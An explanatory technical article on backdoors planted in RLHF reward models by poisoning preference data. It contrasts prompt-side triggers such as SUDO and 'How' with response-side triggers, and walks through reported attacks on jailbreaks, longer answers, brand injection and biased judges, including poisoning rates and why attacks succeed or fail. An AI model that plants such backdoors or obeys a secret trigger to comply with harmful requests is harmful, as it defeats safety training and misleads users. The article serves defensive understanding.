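# Prompt-side and response-side triggers in backdoored reward models

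## How a reward model is trained and how it trains a policy

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people have marked the better of two responses, then use its scores to adjust a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores determine which responses the language model becomes more likely to produce, so anyone who can tamper with the comparisons can indirectly influence the language model.

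An attacker might plant a backdoor in a reward model, meaning a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a string or property of the user's prompt, in which case it changes which response gets the higher score. It can also be a string or property of the response, which then gets a high reward whatever the prompt was. Either kind of backdoor reaches users only if training with the reward model transfers it to the language model.

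### The four stages

The standard pipeline comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text from the internet. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

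In the second stage, people compare responses. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) follows a simpler design from Anthropic, in which a single annotator writes the prompt, reads two responses and picks one. Even honest annotators disagree, so the resulting data are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

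The third stage fits the reward model to these comparisons. In the fourth, policy optimization, the fine-tuned language model answers prompts from a training pool, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels in this stage, relying on the reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

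In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and running the model samples one response from that distribution. A rollout is a response that is sampled from the policy during training and then scored. The policy starts as a copy of the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Another copy, the reference policy, is kept frozen and used to measure how far the policy has moved during training.

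Training recipes have become much more complex since 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes pipelines with many rounds of training, rewards from automatic checks of mathematical answers or code, and sometimes a last step that merges several specialist models into one. Such recipes can still include reward models trained on comparisons. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 finished its training on a mixture of automatic checks and preference reward models. Some methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to backdoor.

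### From comparisons to a score

A comparison says only that one response beat another. To get a number for each response, developers assume a simple statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores. Write r(x, y) for the reward that the model gives to response y on prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

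P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

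Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is the sigmoid of 0.8, or about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If further training widens the difference to 2.0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

If the label is swapped, so that the record names the response with the score of 0.4 as the winner, the difference becomes −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each pair pushes on the scores with a strength of one minus the probability that the reward model currently gives to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the swapped one. The false label therefore pushes more than twice as hard as the correct one would, because the reward model does not yet fit it. One such pair among tens of thousands still has very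 little effect, since the correctly labeled pairs push the other way. Many false pairs can have a larger effect if they share a feature that the correctly labeled pairs lack, because the reward model can then fit both groups by reversing its preference when that feature is present.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither, so the absolute level of a reward means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the level by hand before policy optimization, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, any amount that depends on the prompt alone also cancels out.

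In practice, a reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a number. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. The reward model correctly predicted about 72 percent of the choices made by contractors whose data it was trained on, and about 70 percent of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other at about the same rate, so there was probably little more it could learn from the labels. Even a reward model that works well contradicts more than a quarter of individual human choices, so many false labels could pass as ordinary disagreement.

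### From scores to a policy

Policy optimization looks for a policy π that earns high rewards without straying too far from the reference policy π₀. The quantity to maximize is

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

The first term is the average reward over prompts x from the training pool and responses y drawn from the policy π. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

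If the reference policy gives a response once in a thousand draws and the trained policy gives it once in ten, the natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points each time the response occurs, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.77. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 points, which reduces the same reward to −1.3. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimization, in which a policy drifts towards text that scores well for reasons the human labelers would not endorse. The penalty is less universal than it was, and Lambert notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models switch it off.

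Developers pursue this objective in several ways, and three matter here.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, samples responses from the policy and compares their rewards with the predictions of an additional network, the value function, which is trained to predict reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted one. PPO makes a response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. If the limit is 20 percent, then once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen more than 20 percent above its value at sampling, that rollout stops increasing it. A pattern that earns a very high reward therefore becomes common only over many batches, and the policy has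 to keep producing it during that time.

The second method does without the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a whole group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean ) / standard deviation.

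Four rollouts with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. Training makes the fourth response more likely and the other three less likely, including the third, which may have been a decent answer. A rollout's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If all four had scored 2.0, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group about that prompt. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the part of the algorithm that limits each update, points out that the advantage estimate is less informative when the group is small or its rewards vary little.

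Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of any pattern with an abnormally high reward. If the fourth score rises from 2.0 to 200, its advantage barely changes, and in a group of four it can never exceed the square root of three, about 1.73. Some variants omit the division, so the size of the reward matters again. The rest of GRPO resembles PPO. In the version described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the objective has the same kind of limit on each update and a KL penalty towards a reference model.

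Best-of-N is simpler than either. The policy draws N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring one. The developer can show that response to the user, in which case the reward model acts as a filter and the policy never changes. The developer can also collect the top responses, fine-tune the policy on them as in supervised fine-tuning, and repeat the process with the improved policy. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this second method, with 32 responses per prompt and three rounds. The margin between the top response and the others doesn't matter. Of the four rollouts above, the one that scored 2.0 would enter the new training set, and it would still have entered with a score of 0.61.

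### Which texts the reward model ever scores

A reward model assigns a number to any text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴⁰ different responses of 200 tokens. One dataset that Baumgärtner and colleagues used has 39,000 training prompts. With 32 responses per prompt, one round of best-of-N scores about 1.25 million texts.

The prompts come from a fixed pool and the policy samples the responses from its current distribution, so nobody picks these texts for their reward. Lambert contrasts standard RLHF with textbook reinforcement learning, where an action changes the situation the learner faces next. In standard RLHF, the policy responds once to a given prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. No step of PPO, GRPO or best-of-N searches the reward model for its highest values or gives the policy a list of responses that would have scored well.

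So the reward model influences the policy only through its scores on prompts from the training pool, paired with responses that the policy has sampled. A backdoor changes the reward model's scores on certain texts, and it can affect training only if some of those texts come up. This requires a prompt-side trigger to appear in the pool, or a response-side trigger to appear in the policy's own samples.

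### What the attacker controls

Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. A poisoned comparison is a preference pair that an attacker has altered or added, and the poisoning rate is the share of comparisons that are poisoned. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, a rate of 0.5 percent amounted to 212 conversations and 10 percent to 4,253.

Their attacker is an annotator inside the pipeline who writes some of the prompts and chooses the winning response for each, but a language model generates the responses. Baumgärtner and colleagues assume an outside attacker who slips extra pairs into a public preference dataset and has no control over how developers use it afterwards. This attacker also supplies the responses and can use any wording in them. The difference matters for a pattern that no model would produce unprompted, because an annotator who can only choose between generated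 responses can never reward it.

Both positions are plausible. Preference data are expensive, and Lambert describes budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that open projects cannot afford. Smaller developers therefore often rely on public datasets, which are too large for anyone to read carefully. Harmful prompts do not reveal the attacker either, since safety training needs them to teach refusal.

Neither attacker can intervene in policy optimization, because the policy writes the rollouts and the reward model scores them, with no annotator involved. At that stage, an attacker can only hope that some poisoned prompts reappear in the training pool. Rando and Tramèr assume they do, because Anthropic's published design reuses its prompts. Whether OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT is unknown.

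In some experiments, the attacker has more influence than described above. Both teams also included poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning, where the policy learns to imitate them without the reward model. Rando and Tramèr say that they did this for simplicity and that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack became less effective when the policy and the reward model learned from separate data.

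## What makes a trigger prompt-side or response-side

The same word could serve as either kind of trigger. The two kinds differ in where the word must appear in the reward model's input and in which scores change when it appears there.

Let x be a harmful request, y_safe a refusal and y_harm a response that carries out the request. An intact reward model gives r(x, y_safe) > r(x, y_harm). Write x + t for the same prompt with the string t added. Then t is a prompt-side trigger if, for most such prompts,

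r(x + t, y_harm) > r(x + t, y_safe),

while the order without t stays as it was. Rando and Tramèr define their backdoor this way, as a reversed ranking of the same two responses. The responses need not be a refusal and an act of harmful compliance. A true answer and a false one would do, or a short one and a long one, as long as adding t to the prompt swaps their order.

For a response-side trigger, the prompt stays fixed and the response changes. Write y + s for a response that contains the string s, and y for the same response without it. Then s is a response-side trigger if

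r(x, y + s) > r(x, y)

for most prompts x and most responses y. The difference between the two scores is the bonus. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) tests backdoors of this kind. In its experiments, the attacker alters 1 percent of the training data by adding a fixed word or sentence to a response and labeling that response as the preferred one. The intended result is a reward model that ranks ordinary pairs correctly but picks whichever response contains the trigger.

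Either kind of trigger can be a general property of the text rather than a fixed string. For *PoisonBench*, a benchmark of attacks on preference data, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) added a line giving the current year to every prompt. The year was 2022 or 2023 in clean comparisons and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones. One of the models they trained, Llama-3-8b, then scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and about 27 on prompts dated 2024 or 2025. It also scored 28 on prompts dated 2026 and 32 on prompts dated 2027, years that had not appeared in training. The trigger it had learned was closer to "later than 2023" than to any particular string. On the response side, the property might be length, tone or a favorable opinion of some company.

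### Why a constant added to every response has no effect

To be useful to an attacker, a prompt-side trigger must change the relative rewards of responses to the same prompt, not just raise them all equally. The table gives invented rewards for a refusal and a harmful response to the same request. In the middle column, the trigger adds 5 points to both, and in the last column it reverses their order. The advantages are what GRPO would compute for a group of two rollouts, one of each type.

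| | No trigger | Trigger adds 5 to both | Trigger reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the refusal | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| Reward of harmful compliance | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Predicted probability that the refusal wins | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Advantage of the refusal | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Advantage of harmful compliance | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The rewards in the first two columns train the policy identically. Every answer to a triggered prompt gets the same 5 extra points, so the policy can't increase this bonus by changing its answer. Best-of-N would also pick the refusal in both cases.

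In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount δ(x) that depends on the prompt. This amount cancels out of every comparison, poisoned or clean, so an attacker couldn't plant it even if it were useful.

The constant also drops out of policy optimization. For a given reward function and reference policy π₀, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

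π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the top of the fraction by exp( f(x) / β ) for every response, and multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't move. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this result as a lemma, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) carries it over to training that rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied.

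PPO is a partial exception because the extra 5 points cancel only once its value function has learned to predict them. Until then, the rollouts in the middle column have advantages of roughly 6 and 4, so PPO's updates push towards making both more likely. Over many samples the shared surplus cancels, since the probabilities must still sum to one, but individual updates become noisier. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates for equivalent rewards and count this among the causes of its instability. An attacker might disrupt training this way, but could not steer it towards harmful compliance.

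To steer it, the trigger has to change the rewards of the two responses by different amounts. In the table, the refusal leads by 2 points without the trigger, so the trigger must raise the reward for harmful compliance by more than 2 points relative to the refusal. If it only narrowed the lead to 0.2, GRPO would still give the refusal an advantage of +1 in a group of two, because it divides by the standard deviation, and best-of-N would still keep the refusal. But the size of the lead matters under the formula for π*. With β at 0.5, a lead of 2 points multiplies the odds of refusing by about 55, and a lead of 0.2 multiplies them by only 1.5, so the policy would still comply about as often as the reference policy did. That might be useful to an attacker if the reference policy complied often, but training would still push slightly towards refusal.

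A response-side trigger avoids this problem because two responses to the same prompt can differ in whether they contain it. Suppose the pattern s earns a bonus of 3 points. A harmful compliant response that contains s then scores 2 and beats a plain refusal, which scores 1. The bonus can be the same for every prompt and for good and bad content, but it changes the ranking only if some rollouts in the group contain s and others don't. If both rollouts contain s, the refusal scores 4 and the harmful response scores 2, so the bonus cancels and the refusal wins. If neither contains s, neither gets the bonus.

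The cancellation depends on using the scores to compare responses to the same prompt. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language-model judges that rate a single response from 1 to 5. They poisoned a tenth of a judge's training data and tested it on 80 prompts. A trigger word in the response raised the average rating from 1.51 to 4.90. Putting the word in the instruction instead raised it from 1.46 to 3.81. On a leaderboard of average ratings, the increase from the instruction trigger helps the attacker, because the leaderboard subtracts nothing from it. If a developer used the same ratings as rewards, any part of that increase that was common to all responses to the instruction would cancel.

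### What the attacker gets

A prompt-side trigger t is a secret key that the attacker plants during data collection and types again after deployment to make the policy comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Rando and Tramèr use the trigger word SUDO this way in their experiments. The model behaves normally for other users, and safety tests won't detect the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

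The policy itself must produce a response-side trigger during training. Once training ends, the reward model is no longer used, and the attacker has no trigger to type. If the attack worked, the policy now produces the pattern when ordinary users ask ordinary questions. This reach suits advertising or propaganda better than obtaining forbidden information. Baumgärtner and colleagues, for instance, reward favorable mentions of a chosen entity. Everyone can see these mentions, but a user may not suspect that anyone planned them.

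If the policy never picks up the trigger, the attacker gains nothing from the policy, but the backdoor remains in the reward model and could matter if somebody uses that model to filter outputs or rank competing systems. Tong and colleagues consider an attacker who enters their own language model in such a ranking. They fine-tuned this model to put the trigger into every response, so it didn't have to find the trigger by chance. A poisoned judge preferred the attacker's model to a rival in 95 percent of head-to-head comparisons, compared with 22.5 percent for a clean judge. This shows how strongly a response-side trigger can sway a judge, but it isn't evidence that a policy would pick the trigger up during ordinary training.

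### Longer answers to questions with "How"

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called RankPoison that makes a policy write longer answers, which cost more to generate. RankPoison selects comparisons where the shorter response won, excludes those whose reversal would most damage safety training, and swaps the labels of the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length, without editing any text. The researchers poisoned 5 percent of a safety dataset, trained a reward model on it and then trained a policy, LLaMA-7B, with PPO.

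In the basic version, length is a response-side trigger with no condition on the prompt. The average response grew from 63 tokens to 86, and the poisoned policy gave a longer response than the clean one to 73 percent of test prompts. The same method worked with exclamation marks, which appeared in 76 percent of the poisoned policy's responses and 1.7 percent of the clean policy's.

In another version, the attacker swaps labels only when the prompt contains the word "How". Wang and colleagues reported results separately for prompts with and without this trigger.

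| | With "How": clean | With "How": poisoned | Without: clean | Without: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the reward model scores the longer response higher | 32.9% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
| Prompts answered at greater length than by the clean policy | – | 70.15% | – | 54.37% |

The percentages in the last row are the share of answers that became longer, not how much longer they became. Average length rose by about 24 percent on prompts with "How" and by about 14 percent on the others.

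By the definitions above, "How" is a prompt-side trigger. It reverses the reward model's usual preference for the shorter response, and without it the preference hardly changes. But the case is mixed because the attack also depends on the response's length. In effect, the reward model gives longer responses a bonus only under certain prompts. The policy's behavior was less specific to those prompts than the reward model's, since its answers to other prompts also grew longer. This probably happened because the same network answers all prompts, so learning to write longer answers to some of them affected its answers to the rest.

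Ordinary users also type "How" constantly, and the attack relies on this to raise costs. A prompt-side trigger can therefore work without being secret, because users who know nothing about it can type it by accident.

### Triggers in the prompt, patterns in the answer

The experiments in *BadGPT* use a prompt-side trigger, the string "cf". Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) also write that untruthful responses containing a trigger can receive high rewards, which sounds like a response-side attack. In the experiments, the prompt contains a film review and asks whether its emotion is positive or negative. With "cf" in the question, the trained policy called damning reviews positive. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. Without the trigger, accuracy was 92.6 percent, about a point below that of a policy trained without the attack.

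This is a plain prompt-side trigger, and the setting was very favorable to it. The attacker supplied the reward model and could put the trigger into the prompts used for policy optimization. The policy was GPT-2, a small, old language model, and the question had two possible answers. Both were easy to sample, so the attack only had to reverse their ranking. The result is weak evidence about attacks whose preferred response is rare.

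Fu and colleagues tested two attacks that differ in this respect. In alignment deterioration, the attacker adds a trigger phrase to the prompt and swaps the two responses so that the worse one wins. The text of the responses doesn't change, so this attack is purely prompt-side. In content injection, the attacker adds the trigger phrase and also rewrites the winning response to mention a chosen subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). The model is supposed to mention the subject only when the phrase appears. This attack is mixed, like the "How" version of RankPoison, but it requires more specific content in the response.

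Fu and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimization, so neither attack went through a separate reward model. The definitions still apply because the reward in this method is β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), up to a constant for each prompt. Prompt-side triggers also don't depend on preference data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports planting them in training that scores answers with automatic checks.

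Across 22 models, the pure prompt-side attack lowered helpfulness under the trigger by 21 to 58 points. Content injection, which also needed particular content, varied much more between models. It raised the rate of mentions by an average of 82 percentage points across the four subjects for Qwen-1.5-14b, but by less than one for Yi-1.5-9b. The two attacks used different datasets, poisoning rates and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the pure prompt-side attack had a sizable effect on every model, while content injection failed almost completely on some.

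One reason may be how content injection builds its pairs. The rewritten response replaces the winner of an existing pair and is compared with the same loser. A model can get such a pair right by preferring the better answer, as it would have anyway, without learning much about Tesla. When the labels are swapped, that preference gives the wrong answer, and only the trigger can explain the label.

The trigger phrase also mattered. With SUDO as the trigger, mentions of Tesla rose by 97 percentage points in Llama-3-8b and 99 in Qwen-1.5-14b. With "please", they rose by only 7 and 3 points. Fu and colleagues observe that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. Another disadvantage of a common word is that it also occurs in clean comparisons, where there is no reason for the winning response to mention Tesla.

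For most models, the rate of mentions without the trigger stayed within about 2 points of a clean model's. The largest exception was Llama-2-13b, whose rate of Starbucks mentions shifted by 16 points without the trigger. So the backdoor can affect responses to prompts without the trigger here too, though usually less than it did for "How".

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a mixed attack triggered by a topic. When a prompt concerns AI, the model should express a negative view of AI that nobody asked for. With 10 percent of the pairs poisoned, direct preference optimization taught the models to give the attacker's chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The preference carried over only partly to the models' responses to new prompts. This gap is possible because one response can be a thousand times more likely than another and still almost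 never be generated.

### Text that moves between prompt and response

The assistant's first answer becomes part of the prompt for its second. Many of these experiments use an Anthropic dataset of whole conversations, each with two alternative final responses, so the prompts often contain earlier answers. Suppose a policy writes the rewarded pattern s in its first answer. There, s is part of y, which can receive the bonus. Once the user replies, s is part of x, which is the same for every candidate next answer. If the reward model still adds 3 points because s appears somewhere in the text, every candidate gets them, and the bonus cancels out when they are compared.

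A string in the history can influence the next answer only by reversing the reward model's ranking of the candidates, which makes it a prompt-side trigger. An attacker could in principle design a string that is both a prompt-side and a response-side trigger. The reward model would have to learn each effect from a separate set of comparisons, one teaching it to reward the policy for writing the string and the other teaching it to reward harmful compliance once the string is in the history.

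Whether a trigger is prompt-side or response-side also depends on how the developer sets up training. If the policy writes both sides of the exchange, or several assistant turns, before the reward model scores the whole conversation, an early turn can differ between rollouts and so counts as part of the response. The useful test is whether the responses being compared share the text. A trigger in shared text can matter only by changing how the reward model ranks the responses, while a trigger in text that varies can raise the scores of the responses that contain it.

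The same test applies when a policy copies a string from the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document that contains s. One rollout quotes the sentence with s in it and another paraphrases it. Only the rollout that quotes it has s in the response and earns the bonus. The trigger is still response-side, even though having s in the prompt makes the policy more likely to write it. A trigger such as SUDO is prompt-side. It takes effect when it is in the prompt, and the policy gains nothing by repeating it unless the reward model also gives a bonus for the word in the response.

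### Where a mixed attack can fail

A mixed attack needs the trigger in the prompt and the rewarded pattern in the response to that prompt. Suppose a developer trains with a reward model that favors a brand name when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. If 3 percent of the training prompts contain the phrase and the policy mentions the brand in one response in a thousand, only 3 rollouts in 100,000 will have both. In a best-of-N round of 1.25 million rollouts, that is about 37.

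The "How" version of RankPoison is also mixed, but it is much more likely to succeed. The word occurs in a sizable minority of the prompts, and two answers to the same question nearly always differ in length, so the reward model almost always has a difference to reward. In *BadGPT*, the model had only two possible answers. The success of these attacks therefore doesn't show that a language model would learn to produce a rare phrase in its answers as easily, whatever bonus the reward model gave it.

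A developer can also use the distinction to predict which changes to the pipeline will stop an attack. Running policy optimization on fresh prompts removes a rare prompt-side trigger such as SUDO from training, which also defeats a mixed attack that depends on one. It would do little against "How", which would also appear in fresh prompts, and nothing against an unconditional bonus for length, which needs no particular prompt. An attack with a response-side trigger depends on how often the policy writes the pattern without being asked to.

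## How a prompt-side trigger reaches the policy

Suppose an annotator adds the word SUDO to the end of some harmful requests and, for each one, marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The reward model can fit these comparisons by reversing its usual ranking whenever the prompt contains SUDO. The developer then reuses the same prompts for policy optimization. If the policy complies with a request that ends in SUDO, the response gets a high score, and the update makes compliance after that word more likely. Once the policy generalizes this connection, it also complies with harmful requests that end in SUDO but were not in the training data.

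Rando and Tramèr tested the attack along this whole route. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the part of Anthropic's preference dataset in which annotators picked the less harmful response. To simulate the attacker, they took a random share of these conversations, added SUDO to the prompts and swapped the labels.

### The reversal in the reward model

The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models on about 2,200 test pairs, with and without the trigger. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the response that people judged safer.

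| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

An accuracy of 28 percent is close to a complete reversal. The unpoisoned 7B model contradicts the human label on about 27 percent of pairs, so flipping all its rankings would lower its accuracy to about 27 percent. Adding 212 poisoned conversations moved the 7B model two thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and a poisoning rate of 5 percent moved it nearly all the way. Accuracy without the trigger barely changed at any poisoning rate.

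Accuracy counts only which response scores higher, so Rando and Tramèr also compared the gap between the two responses' scores with and without SUDO. At higher poisoning rates, the pairs in which the safer response led by the most without SUDO tended to be the ones in which the harmful response led by the most with it. The accuracy figures therefore only partly reflect how much stronger the reversal becomes.

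The wording of the trigger hardly mattered. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, gave similar results. Instead of choosing comparisons at random, one simulated attacker poisoned only the pairs that differed most in harmfulness, and another poisoned only conversations about murder. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, both attacks were weaker than random selection, with accuracies under the trigger of 49.1 and 54.4 percent. At 3 percent, both were stronger, with accuracies of 29.0 and 30.2 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for random selection.

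### The weaker effect on the policy

Rando and Tramèr next trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO for one pass through the prompts. To save compute, they used only the 7B reward models. They tested each policy on 224 held-out prompts, with and without SUDO, and scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed SUDO from the prompts before scoring so that any difference in reward came from the response.

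With no poisoned data, SUDO had no effect on the policy. No backdoor appeared in the policies at poisoning rates below 5 percent, even though the reward models preferred the harmful response in most triggered pairs at 0.5 percent. At 5 percent, SUDO made policies of both sizes give harmful responses, and at 10 percent the effect was stronger. The attack therefore needed ten times as much poisoned data to change the policy as to reverse most of the reward model's rankings. In this dataset, 5 percent is about 2,100 conversations, and Rando and Tramèr say such rates are probably impractical for an attacker.

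They also got the attack to work at 3 percent by training the policy on the prompts twice, though the backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5 percent. Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3 percent, but that policy complied readily with triggered requests about murder and much less with requests about other kinds of harm.

The 5 percent threshold depends partly on how it was measured. Each response was generated by taking the most likely token at every step, which shows what the policy does by default but hides less likely behavior. Suppose a poisoning rate of 3 percent had raised the probability of compliance under SUDO from 5 percent to 30 percent. The policy would still usually refuse, so this test could miss the change, but an attacker who sampled ten responses to the same question would probably get at least one that complied. The threshold is therefore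 the poisoning rate at which harmful compliance becomes the policy's usual response, and weaker effects may begin at lower rates.

A backdoor with a prompt-side trigger does not necessarily weaken when it passes from the reward model to the policy. In Shi and colleagues' film-review experiment, where conditions favored the attacker and 10 percent of the comparisons were poisoned, the backdoor worked on 97.2 percent of triggered inputs in the reward model and slightly more in the policy.

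### Generalization to new requests

When the attack succeeded, SUDO worked on requests and topics that had not appeared in training. To find out which stage was responsible, Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned 7B models on the poisoned data by imitation alone, at the 5 and 10 percent rates where the PPO attack had worked. These models did not become generally harmful under SUDO. Rando and Tramèr concluded that reinforcement learning had made the backdoor universal.

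Later experiments suggest that this conclusion holds for their setup rather than for supervised fine-tuning in general. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples, a tenth of which paired a harmful request ending in SUDO with a helpful answer. On held-out harmful requests, the model complied 79 percent of the time with the trigger and 14.5 percent without it. However, these requests came from the same dataset as the training requests, so the test was less demanding than one with unfamiliar kinds of harm.

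*Backdoors in RLVR* compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using 200 poisoned examples for each. On ordinary harmful requests, the success rate was 78.8 percent for the fine-tuned model and 68.9 percent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. On harmful coding and agent tasks that differed from the training requests, the rates were 38.9 percent and 81.9 percent. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches something broader than the examples themselves. But the fine-tuned model's trigger was a short word, while the other model's was a long set of instructions, and the instructions alone may have raised its success rate.

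### Why the policy needs more poison than the reward model

Every poisoned comparison pairs a harmful response with a safer one and falsely labels the harmful one as better. Each time the reward model trains on it, the label pushes the model towards ranking the harmful response higher. A triggered prompt in the PPO pool comes without a response, so it pushes the policy towards compliance only if the policy samples a compliant response.

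The number of rollouts that can teach compliance under the trigger is roughly

M = N · ρ · k · p,

where N is the number of prompts in the pool, ρ the share that contain the trigger, k the number of rollouts per prompt over the whole of training, and p the probability that the policy complies with a triggered request. Rando and Tramèr's pool had about 42,500 prompts. If PPO draws one rollout for each and the policy complies a tenth of the time, a rate of 5 percent gives about 213 useful rollouts, and a rate of 0.5 percent gives 21. The real p is unknown and changes as training goes on.

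The policy's compliance with triggered requests probably falls at first. If 5 percent of prompts contain the trigger, there are 19 clean prompts for every triggered one, and the reward model rewards refusal on nearly all the clean ones. Until the policy treats a request with SUDO differently from the same request without it, learning to refuse clean prompts also makes it refuse triggered ones. The backdoor therefore has to form while the policy still produces enough compliant responses to learn from. This problem doesn't arise when training the reward model, because the harmful responses are fixed in its data.

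Rando and Tramèr suggest another explanation, that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate disagreement among annotators. This doesn't fit their own results very well, because such disagreement affects the reward model first, and the reward model was easy to poison. They also suspected that training only for harmlessness might make the policy refuse everything, leaving no compliance to reinforce. They tested this at a 3 percent poisoning rate by training for helpfulness as well, which made no difference to the backdoor.

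A more basic difficulty is that the poisoning rate controls two things. Poisoning more comparisons strengthens the reward model's reversal, and it also increases the number of triggered prompts during PPO, because those prompts come from the same pool. Rando and Tramèr mention both effects, but their main experiments increase them together, so the results don't show which one was insufficient at lower rates.

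Between 4 and 5 percent, the 7B reward model's accuracy under the trigger fell only from 30.4 to 28.2, which could be mostly chance with 2,200 test pairs. Over the same range, the pool gained about 430 triggered prompts and the backdoor appeared. The number of triggered prompts may therefore have been the bottleneck, although the reversed leads may also have grown larger.

The two-pass run also suggests that exposure matters. It kept the reward model from the 3 percent attack and doubled the number of times the policy was trained on a triggered prompt, to about 2,550. A single pass at 5 percent had only 2,100 but produced a stronger backdoor. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the rate of triggered prompts matters more than their number. But the second pass doubled the clean prompts too, and with them the pressure to refuse. It also repeated old requests instead of adding new ones,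 which may be less useful for learning a general rule.

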